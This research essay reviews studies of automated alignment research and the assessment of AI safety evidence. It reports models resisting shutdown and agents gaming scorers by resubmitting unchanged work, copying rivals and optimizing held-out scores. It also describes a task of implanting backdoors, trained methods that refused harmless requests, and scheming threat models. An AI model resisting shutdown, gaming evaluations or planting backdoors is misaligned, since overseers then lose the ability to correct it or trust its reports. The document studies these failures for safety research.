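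A commenter on Palisade's original post, nostalgebraist, suspected that the models were behaving as if a hidden grader would score them at the end, as happens in reinforcement learning. If so, describing shutdown as the way to earn points should stop them resisting. This guess led to one of the most useful experiments in the shutdown dispute. With a prompt that described shutdown this way, o3 and two settings of o4-mini never avoided shutdown in 100 runs each, and codex-mini avoided it once in 100.

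nostalgebraist then added a line much like Palisade's warning that the model would never run again. A survival drive predicts that resistance should return, as it had increased under Palisade's prompts. It appeared in only four of 400 runs.

This does not establish that the models imagine a grader. The new prompt also explained more clearly how to get questions and submit answers, which might have been enough. nostalgebraist had refined the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini, so o3 was the fairest test. nostalgebraist presented the grader idea as an intuition and was unsure what to conclude. Another commenter split the idea into several versions, including one in which the models believe a grader is watching and one in which they may well know there isn't one but don't care.

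A provisional explanation is most useful when its author also says what would count against it. Palisade's preferred explanation, the task-completion account, makes a prediction that none of these studies tested. If developers gave copies of one model different amounts of reinforcement learning on problem-solving, then gave them all the same shutdown instructions, the copies with more of that training should resist shutdown more often. If they did not, even though all the copies understood the instructions equally well, that result would count against the explanation.

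## What happened when AI agents ran alignment research?

Testing that prediction would require training several copies of a model, measuring each one and comparing the results. Much alignment research consists of this kind of work, and in 2026 Anthropic gave some of it to teams of Claude agents. The agents found training methods that worked, often better than the ones people had proposed, but the experiments mostly did not establish why they worked.

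### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak language model supervise the training of a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked whether AI agents could find better ways to do this.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The strong model learned from a teacher about an eighth of its size, and each method received a score:

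performance gap recovered = (strong model's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy if trained on correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, shared their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

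The two people only tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so the test data worked more like practice data. Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways the researchers had not predicted. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the team detected and disqualified these entries. On maths and coding tasks, some shortcuts also worked on test questions from a different source, so a test on unfamiliar data would not have exposed them.

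Testing the methods on new tasks was a better check. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was about twice the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

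Wen and colleagues suspect they measured Sonnet 4's preferences too crudely for the method to work. They also say that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. A richer measure of the model's preferences would help distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers had not tried one.

### Ten alignment failures

The weak-teacher problem was unusually easy to automate because it had a single objective score. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a more varied set of ten problems, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception under pressure, obeying disguised harmful requests, and hiding uncertainty (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). For each problem, the researchers chose three to five public benchmarks and a small open model that did badly on them.

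A run worked as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the research literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the guide and the results so far, and each proposed a training method.
3. Each agent described its method in a short paper. Other models checked the paper against the code and enforced the rules, which banned using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's behaviour.
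4. The method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scored the model and posted the result to a leaderboard. The agent then began again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it had tried.

Runs lasted up to 48 hours. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model's performance and a perfect score that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so agents had to improve performance on every benchmark to score above zero. For example, a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although the arithmetic mean would be 53%.

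The researchers then tested the methods in three further ways.

| Test | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out benchmark | Different data, scenarios or type of task | The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Petri, an automated audit | Scenarios invented by an AI auditor, in conversations of one to five turns | The chosen method was safer in almost every comparison |
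| Larger models | 1.8 to 4.7 times the original size | The improvement persisted |

For the last two tests, Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so the audit is more independent evidence. But the agents, the auditor and its judge were all Claude models, so they might miss the same problems.

For all ten failures, the winning methods also made the models worse at following instructions, with drops of 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but all ten together probably aren't. A check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but it would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's announcement nevertheless says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", while the paper says they "largely" preserved capabilities.

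In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was optimising directly for the Petri audit, so a different test is needed to confirm the result.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

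The research team implemented each person's idea as written, and the people never saw a score, whereas the agents could revise their ideas after every result. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

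Anthropic's headline figures for deception are especially easy to misread. Agents closed 85% of the gap and humans 20%, but the human figure is the average for six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human method.

The researchers also gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 new runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores, which suggests that the agents did not need a person to choose the starting point on problems with good benchmarks. Human knowledge may still have helped, because all the agents had read a survey of human research.

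### A paper frozen before the result

Each agent had to finish its short paper before training began. The paper explained why the failure occurs and why the proposed method should fix it, cited at least five earlier works, and described the data and training. The system then locked the text and attached it to the score. Chen and colleagues did this so that "a finding cannot be rationalized after the fact".

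Freezing the paper stops an agent from rewriting its explanation to suit the result or making a cautious statement firmer in later drafts. Another model compares the paper with the code, so readers can be more confident that the agent ran the method it described.

But rival explanations may predict the same success, and the template did not require agents to give rivals or name a result that would count against the proposed mechanism. An agent writing its hundredth paper had seen many earlier scores and could fit its explanation to them. The explanation given for the winning method may look well supported simply because the method won.

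The best method against deception shows the problem. The agent trained a model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. It also showed the model true and false statements in identical settings, so that the model would correct the false ones without contradicting everything it read. In its paper, the agent said that this pairing made the model respond to whether a statement was true. Chen and colleagues repeat this account, describing the method as "forcing the edit to route on truth".

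The method closed 82% of the gap, but it used six kinds of training example, and any of the others might have produced much of the gain. Retraining the model without the true statements would help show what the pairing contributed, but the researchers report no such test.

A human-written proposal on the same failure did name one rival explanation in advance. It included a check on whether the trained model hedged more often, because a model that "stops expressing beliefs would look safer while being less honest". Freezing a paper in advance can therefore help test an explanation if the paper commits the researcher to checks like this one.

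### Converging on known methods

The agents soon settled on a few approaches. On sycophancy, 98% of proposals used one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another. But on two of the failures they were trying to fix, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it began to score better.

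The evidence is mixed on whether this narrowing hurts the agents' results. In the April study, agents assigned different directions, even vague ones, did much better than agents without them. The undirected agents quickly converged on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times the human baseline. Each condition had only one team of nine, so chance could account for some of the difference.

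The August study tested this more thoroughly. It ran three kinds of team seven times each on jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests. The first kind received no idea from a human, the second shared a single human idea, and the third gave each of its five agents a different one. The researchers sorted the proposals into eight families of methods and measured their spread on a scale from 0 bits (all in one family) to 3 bits (spread equally over all eight).

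Teams given five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams sharing one idea started at 1.5, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals. All the teams ended near 0.4 bits. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance. Across the ten main runs, breadth of ideas also did not predict better scores.

Results on other machine learning tasks have been just as inconsistent. *FML-bench* (2025) found that, among agents using the same language model, those that explored more diverse solutions tended to do better. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 tasks and found no significant association between diversity and final performance, but agents that made quick early progress did better.

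The first version of the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that runs reached about 80% of their final score a quarter of the way through, and infers that the exploratory phase was the productive one. But this timing doesn't show that diversity caused the gains, because the study's measure of diversity fell only slightly over the runs and most searches find the easy improvements first.

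These results are about finding a method that works. Someone who needs only one can stop after finding it, at the risk of missing a better one. But explaining a failure also requires ruling out rival explanations.

Trying 150 variations on one technique is a poor way to search for rivals, so by Dellsén's reasoning, finding none provides little reassurance. The agents' agreement also adds little, because they used the same model, read the same survey and copied each other's successes.

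To learn what made the sycophancy methods work, Chen and colleagues had to run a separate experiment that repeated the search with limits on what the agents could use.

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on examples from public datasets | 6.0% |
| Ordinary training on any examples they could construct | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
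| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

The kind of training seems to have mattered more than the data. Chen and colleagues ran each restricted search only once and call the result a case study. An agent trying to top the leaderboard would have little reason to run this experiment, because the restrictions were likely to lower its score.

Agents sometimes investigate what makes their methods work. In the April study, they often removed parts of a method to see which affected the score. Those experiments can show that a part is necessary without showing why.

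### Why one benchmark was not enough

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents optimise a single benchmark. A team of agents working on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it reads, closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third.

The researchers repeated the experiment with three teams, each optimising a different jailbreak benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark. But when they tested each team's winner on three measures that team had not optimised, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

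A model can score better on one safety benchmark because it has become less willing to help with harm, because it has learned to recognise the benchmark's style of question, or because it refuses more requests of every kind. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations. A benchmark with a different style can test whether the model learned to recognise the style, and a set of harmless requests can test whether it refuses more of everything.

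Excessive refusal was a problem. On one benchmark, the methods the researchers rejected for refusing too much closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those they accepted. With some rejected methods, the model answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. In a week-long run that targeted ten kinds of misbehaviour together, the highest-scoring method got 48 out of 100 but failed the check for excessive refusal, and the best acceptable method got 22.

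For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard, rating the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. Using several benchmarks helped, but higher-scoring methods still did not always lead to safer behaviour.

| Method's position on the leaderboard | Deception (lower is safer) | Prompt injection (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
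| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard had already achieved most of the improvement. For deception, the lowest-ranked method had a positive benchmark score but made the model behave worse than it did without training.

The researchers list three possible reasons for the small gains near the top. The benchmarks may not measure anything further that matters to the audit, the small models may be close to the safest behaviour they can learn, or progress may continue too slowly for four methods to reveal it. They say they have not run the experiments needed to choose among these explanations.

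### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Trying to win can also draw the agents away from the research question. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to look for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted unchanged work in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 produced a method that the researchers reported as a winner.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes three runs in which this drift was easier to see. Each run used four to six Claude agents that competed on a leaderboard, and most runs lasted about 16 hours.

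In the first run, the agents had to teach a model groups of artificial concepts without making it less coherent. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had done useful work. A closer look showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor and two had begun optimizing for the held-out score. The run still produced a reasonable result.

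The second run was the most successful. The agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and make it survive further training. Their early methods reached the top of the scoring scale almost immediately. The agents then designed harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. When the researchers repeated the run, much the same thing happened.

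Arcadia Impact's researchers think the useless score helped, because it left the agents free to pursue the purpose of the task. This is plausible, but the task may also have suited the agents, who could measure for themselves whether a backdoor survived. Running the same task with a score that had room to rise would help show which explanation is right.

In the third run, the researchers told the agents what to conclude. They asked for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had "parasitised" the AI safety community, and an AI judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had noticed that the judge's scores varied by chance, and they focused on getting a lucky score.

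The researchers asked the agents to try new things, changed the scoring, and gave them a better draft to build on. After each intervention, the agents went back to optimizing for the score. Agents in a second run, with a different Claude model and no interventions, also optimized for the score.

Here people had chosen the conclusion before the agents began. The agents could look for supporting evidence, but the task gave them no way to report that the claim was false. Arcadia Impact acknowledges that the fixed conclusion may also have encouraged the score-chasing by suggesting that misrepresenting results was acceptable. Researchers could test this by giving other agents the same subject as an open question, with the same judge and leaderboard.

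Both runs also chose the same main evidence, the share of a popular AI testing tool's changes that Claude had written, though nobody had suggested it. Both used Claude models and had to reach the same conclusion, so their agreement may not be independent support for the argument.

### Misjudging a run

Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions, and the agents' descriptions became harder to understand as the work went on. One title from the backdoor run referred to a result that "completes the keying x meta 2x2". Researchers who can't read everything have to rely on an overall impression, and at Arcadia Impact those impressions misled them. The researcher on the first run missed the score-chasing. The researcher on the repeat of the third run dismissed all of it and missed periods of real work, including one in which a restarted agent collected and analysed posts from an online forum.

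Asking an AI system to read the logs may not correct a first impression. The researchers suspect that confirmation bias will lead someone who already has a view of a run to ask the system to look for what they expect to find. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if people then combine many such results, even correct research could lead to an overconfident safety assessment.

Arcadia Impact's best tool so far is questioning agents during a run. The researchers copy an agent's conversation and ask the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently without a competition. Another model rates from 0 to 100 how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour match what the researchers wanted. The researchers found the score-chasing in the first run by looking at where this rating dropped, and the useful work in the third by looking at where it rose. One agent said that without the competition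 it would have stopped trying for lucky scores much earlier.

The researchers warn that an agent could lie in these interviews. A commenter on the post added that an agent may answer a direct question with what it predicts the questioner wants to hear. Asking about competition could also lead an agent to blame competition, simply by drawing attention to it. The question goes to a copy of the agent, so it can't change the original's later work, but it can still influence the copy's answer.

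Some evidence also suggests that the competition isn't the whole explanation. Another commenter ran a single agent on an image-processing task and told it that only a hidden final test mattered. Its last 13 submissions were still variations on one algorithm optimized for the visible score.

The first commenter suggested comparing the agents' answers with their submissions, which record what they did. Cases where the two disagree would be the most informative, such as an agent that describes a sincere research goal while resubmitting the same work. Arcadia Impact has the records to do this and can question copies of the agents after a run ends, but it has not published the comparison.

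## How can sound studies add up to false confidence about a model's safety?

A developer deciding whether to release a powerful model has to combine the results of many studies, and AI agents may soon carry out most of them. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the combined judgement could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

In one plan, people and AI agents produce an overall safety assessment of the next, more capable agent, estimating the probability that it is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the risk looks low enough, the developer puts the new agent to work, partly on assessing its own successor, and people do less of the research each time.

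The argument assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming either. They may cheat on a test to get a better score, but they have no hidden plan to undermine the work. Bowkis and colleagues agree that sabotage would be dangerous, and that researchers might also find no way to make the next agent safe, in which case the researchers would at least know they had failed. The paper sets both problems aside to focus on researchers who wrongly believe they have succeeded.

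### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can directly measure whether a powerful model is aligned, so researchers measure proxies.
2. Working out what the proxies show takes judgements that people get systematically wrong.
3. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers tend to make the mistakes that those reviewers miss.
4. A developer may act on a wrong assessment before anyone finds the mistake.

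A proxy might be a test of honesty, a reading of the model's internal activity, or an experiment on a weaker model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. In the last case, somebody has to decide how well the results apply to a stronger model, which is a fuzzy task. Some fuzzy tasks can be supervised well because people judge them reliably, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't state the rule they use. But people have a worse record of judging which scientific ideas are right.

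Training agents on human approval makes this worse because they lose reward only for the errors that reviewers notice, so training mainly removes those. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being studied that it is being tested.

The evidence for this premise is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures show that trained models still make serious errors, but researchers caught these errors. Measuring how many errors reviewers miss would require giving them work whose faults are already known.

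The fourth premise sets alignment apart from most science. Physicists' mistaken belief in the aether did little harm before later experiments corrected it. Developers can also correct a mistaken assessment of a model that is too weak to do much damage. The premise applies fully only to a model that could cause irreversible harm before anyone noticed. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch.

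### Ten studies that agree

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment can fail even when every study in it is correct within its stated uncertainty. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will be too confident that the agent is not scheming.

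The error can be large. Suppose each of ten studies reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is not. One such report multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9 / 0.3, or 3. If the studies are independent, ten such reports multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Someone who started with even odds would end up 99.998% sure that the model is safe.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes all ten studies report "safe" regardless of the truth. The probability of ten "safe" reports is then:

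- if the model is safe: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.414
- if the model is unsafe: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ = 0.100

The ten reports therefore multiply the odds by only about 4.1, which raises a 50% probability to about 81%. The table shows the results for other numbers of studies, if they all report "safe".

| Studies | Odds multiplied by, if independent | Odds multiplied by, with a 10% chance of a shared flaw | Probability of safety, starting from even odds, with the possible flaw |
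|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 2 | 9 | 4.6 | 82% |
| 4 | 81 | 6.4 | 87% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 4.1 | 81% |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 2.1 | 68% |
| 50 | 7 × 10²³ | 1.05 | 51% |

After the fourth study, each additional "safe" report makes it less likely that the model is safe. If the studies work, a safe model would get ten "safe" reports out of ten only 35% of the time, but the flaw guarantees that result. Ten "safe" reports therefore raise the probability of the flaw from 10% to 39%.

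In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out the mathematics of this effect and applied it to police line-ups. If one line-up in 10,000 is so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not, then ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence of guilt than three who agree. They also describe a rule of ancient Jewish law that required a court to acquit a defendant it had unanimously condemned to death.

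If one of the ten studies found the model unsafe, that would rule out a flaw that makes every study find it safe, and the odds that the model is safe would rise by a factor of about 2,800. This result assumes that the flaw, if present, always affects all ten studies. A real flaw might affect only eight or nine of them, so a developer shouldn't take one "unsafe" result as reassurance.

The chance that studies share a flaw limits how much they can raise the odds that a model is safe, however many there are. If that chance is 10%, no number of "safe" reports can multiply the odds by more than 10. If researchers tested the shared assumption and cut the chance that it was wrong to 1%, the same ten reports would multiply the odds by about 35 and bring the probability of safety to 97%. Ten more studies that relied on the untested assumption would raise the probability much less, even if they all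 reported "safe".

### Do AI agents share flaws?

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of shared error. Agents with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the same training data are likely to make similar mistakes. The people who review the agents' work share biases. Studies also share methods and assumptions, no matter who carries them out.

Nobody has measured how often alignment studies by AI agents share a flaw. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which several language models judge the same material. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by giving each of five small open models two different prompts, and asked them which of two responses was better. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the judges always go wrong together.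 A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The ten judges' votes contained about as much information as votes from 3.5 independent judges. At that level of correlation, this effective number would stay below five however many judges the researchers added. It doesn't predict how often the majority is right.

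More accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies did not help, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that as models improve, their mistakes become more alike.

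Shared training can also make models' errors more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher error correlations between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. In one of Hossain's tests, two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The agents within each team in Anthropic's alignment runs were even more alike, because they were copies of a single model.

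*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, mostly on judging how one short text relates to another. Together, the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges. When all nine agreed on the main dataset, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas the rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that panels of people were equivalent to four to six independent judges, but this comparison favours people because the same people's majority view defined the right answer.

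These experiments are good evidence that agreement between models means less than it seems to. But they are not a basis for the 10% in the worked example, because judging short texts is very different from designing and interpreting a safety study.

### Starting with work that people can check

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is more optimistic than the paper Bowkis and colleagues published about a year later. Carlsmith distinguishes research that people can check by experiment or formal proof from conceptual research, which they can check only by thinking and arguing about it. He argues that agents should start with experimental research, because people have a good record of judging it. The agents could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI systems, including systems that do conceptual research.

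This order of work is sensible, and Anthropic's runs support the first step, since agents made progress on alignment failures that had good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

But experiments don't remove the problem of combining evidence. All ten studies in the example could be repeatable experiments, and every repetition would still rely on the same faulty assumption. Similarly, a proof can establish that a system meets a formal definition of safety, but not that the definition covers every danger.

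Carlsmith concedes that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, is partly conceptual, because somebody has to turn different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that doing this for the first agents that match top human researchers won't require much conceptual work from AI. The disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is therefore mostly about how much difficult judgement remains after the experiments. If one experiment could settle whether a model was scheming, nobody would need to combine results, but the argument Bowkis and colleagues make gets stronger the more an assessment depends on many inconclusive ones.

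### Discounting research by AI

Another reply is that careful readers will be less persuaded by research done by AI than by human research, because they will know that some of it is wrong but not which parts. On this view, the main problem is lost productivity, because it might take millions of papers written by AI to persuade people as much as thousands of human-written ones.

Readers will probably discount the studies, but discounting each one separately isn't enough. Suppose a reader gives each of the ten studies half its normal weight, so that it multiplies the odds by 1.7 (the square root of 3) instead of 3. Together they still multiply the odds by 243, nearly 60 times too much. To reach the right answer, each study would have to multiply the odds by only 1.15, and by less if there were more studies. The discount has to apply to the group as a whole, and its size depends on what the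 studies have in common.

Heavily discounting the evidence also leaves people close to their original opinions, which offers little protection if the person deciding on a release was already confident that the model was safe.

### Are human researchers any better?

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also share assumptions, misjudge evidence and overlook one another's mistakes. They claim that automation makes these faults harder to detect, because agents are more alike, produce more work than people can read closely, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

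This seems likely but isn't established. Kohli's comparison is weak evidence for it, and no study has compared shared errors in alignment research by people and by AI. Agents also have an advantage, because reviewers who spot a recurring mistake can instruct every agent to avoid it, though this doesn't help with mistakes reviewers can't see. Even if human research is more reliable, there may be too little of it to keep up with the development of new models. The comparison matters when choosing who should do the research, but it doesn't make an overconfident assessment any safer.

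### Combining evidence that isn't independent

Safety engineers have long had to combine evidence from different sources. In a safety case, evidence supports small claims, which together support a larger one. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which Bowkis and colleagues cite as a source of possible methods, calculates confidence in the main claim by multiplying the confidence in each small one. Ten small claims with 95% confidence each would give about 60% confidence in the main claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this approach to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and notes that the multiplication assumes the claims are independent.

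A more cautious formula adds up the doubts about each claim, and it holds whether or not the claims are independent. Ten claims with 5% doubt each leave at least 50% confidence. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either formula for general use, because both give very low confidence in any large argument and mostly ignore how its parts are related. Their new method uses different calculations depending on how the claims are related, such as whether they cover separate dangers or address the same danger in different ways, but assessors still have to judge which relationship applies.

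A Bayesian belief network represents those relationships in a diagram. Arrows run to each piece of evidence from whatever it depends on, and each item has a table of probabilities. In the example, adding one item for the shared flaw, with arrows to all ten studies, would reduce the 59,049 to 4.1.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built such a network for software backed by testing and a check that it met its specification. A mistake in the specification could also affect the standard testers used to judge the results. In one plausible case, adding a second line of evidence cut the remaining doubt to a third. In other cases, adding one lowered confidence in the software even though the new evidence entirely supported it. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this would happen with real experts and systems.

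Their network had only six variables, but an expert had to supply 12 numbers to analyse a single combination of results. A network for hundreds of alignment studies would need many more numbers, and it could include only the dependencies somebody had thought of. Bowkis and colleagues warn that checking studies in pairs would miss links that appear only in larger groups. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

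Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers. Alignment researchers could do something similar with weak models they deliberately gave hidden goals. They would still have to judge whether a much stronger model would evade the same tests.

A developer could also reduce the amount of evidence to combine. An agent could pick out the most important studies, but people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. The new studies' score would depend on how well a separate agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. This could make the research much easier to review. But if the original studies shared a flaw, the new ones could score well by reproducing it.

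Another approach is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. In AI debate, for example, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Debate suits a chain of deductions, where one false step refutes the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing method of this kind can properly recombine uncertain judgements that depend on one another. As a first step, they propose testing how well agents predict sets of related events, because researchers can check those predictions.

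Using different methods would help even without a perfect model of how the studies are linked. If the ten studies belonged to two groups of five, each group with a separate 10% chance of a shared flaw, ten "safe" results would multiply the odds of safety by about 38 instead of 4.1. That would raise a 50% probability of safety to 97%. However, it is difficult to find methods whose flaws are really separate. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of them could fail under the same conditions. Their analysis was theoretical, so it can't show how often the techniques would fail together in practice.

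Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the Bowkis paper, has since co-founded the research organisation Resolution, as 80,000 Hours reported in an interview with him. Resolution doubts that experiments at AI companies will give developers strong reasons for confidence before they train a superintelligent system. It plans to combine theory with experiments and automate much of the work, but acknowledges all of its approaches could fail.

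## Which checks could preserve uncertainty in an automated research pipeline?

Combining studies cannot recover doubts that were left out of them. If a research agent writes up a guess as a finding, whoever assesses a model's safety will count it as evidence. Developers can try to prevent this with checks at each step from research question to report. The table lists six checks in the order a pipeline would apply them.

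| Check | Clinical counterpart | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Log every hypothesis and each change of belief | Structured reflection | Tested, but not for accuracy |
| Reserve some experiments for unexplored regions | Re-examining the whole patient | Problem shown, remedy only proposed |
| Limit false positives however many tests the agent runs | Rules for stopping a drug trial early | Tested |
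| Give a critic a separate role | Second opinion | Tested mostly together with other changes |
| Name the missing evidence in the report | Writing "not yet diagnosed" | Mostly proposed |
| Plant questions that the evidence can't settle | Laboratory samples with known contents | Only proposed for whole pipelines |

### A log of every hypothesis

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which makes an agent keep a permanent log of its explanations.

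1. The agent registers a hypothesis, something it predicts, and the probability that it is true, with a reason.
2. After an experiment, the agent attaches the result to the hypothesis and states a new probability. The software keeps the old probability unless the agent certifies that the result is trustworthy.
3. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and refuted only if it is 0.2 or less. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it marks it "dormant" and explains why.

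Nobody can delete or overwrite an entry in an append-only log, so a reader can see the agent's assessment at each point and which result changed it. In the case of the man with the brain tumour, such a log would have shown that confidence in the vasculitis diagnosis rose to certainty without new evidence to justify it.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol with GPT-5.5 on three questions in materials science. The agent had to work out which crystal structure a simulation method favours for each compound in a family, and why. On one question, it gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, and the evidence reduced this to 0.14. A revised version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18.

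A second agent, with the same model and research tools but no log, spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. This comparison is biased towards the protocol, because the first agent had a tool for recording beliefs and the researchers counted an update whenever it used the tool to change a probability. They did not compare how often the two agents reached correct conclusions.

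The agent never overturned a hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that it may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. If ten independent hypotheses each had an 80% chance of being true, all ten would be true only about 11% of the time, so a long run of successes would suggest that the starting probabilities were too low or the tests too weak. But these hypotheses were not independent, since many refined or combined earlier ones. The combined hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, so a typical one met the threshold for support before the agent had run any new test.

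The agent also left no hypothesis open at the end of these runs, but only because the researchers counted dormant hypotheses as settled. Some were dormant because a better version had replaced them. A hypothesis that the agent could not test would also be labeled dormant, even though it would still be an open question.

By itself, the log makes mistakes easier to find but does little to prevent them, because the agent chooses the probabilities and vouches for its own evidence. The rules don't require a catch-all hypothesis or make the probabilities of rival explanations add up to 100%, so an agent could give several rivals high probabilities at once. Developers could easily add both requirements. Takahara and Mizoguchi propose a separate agent to audit the evidence but haven't tested one.

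### Experiments outside the current hypotheses

Once an agent has a list of possible explanations, the standard advice is to run the experiment for which their predictions differ most. This works well if the true explanation is on the list. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, tested what happens when the true explanation is missing.

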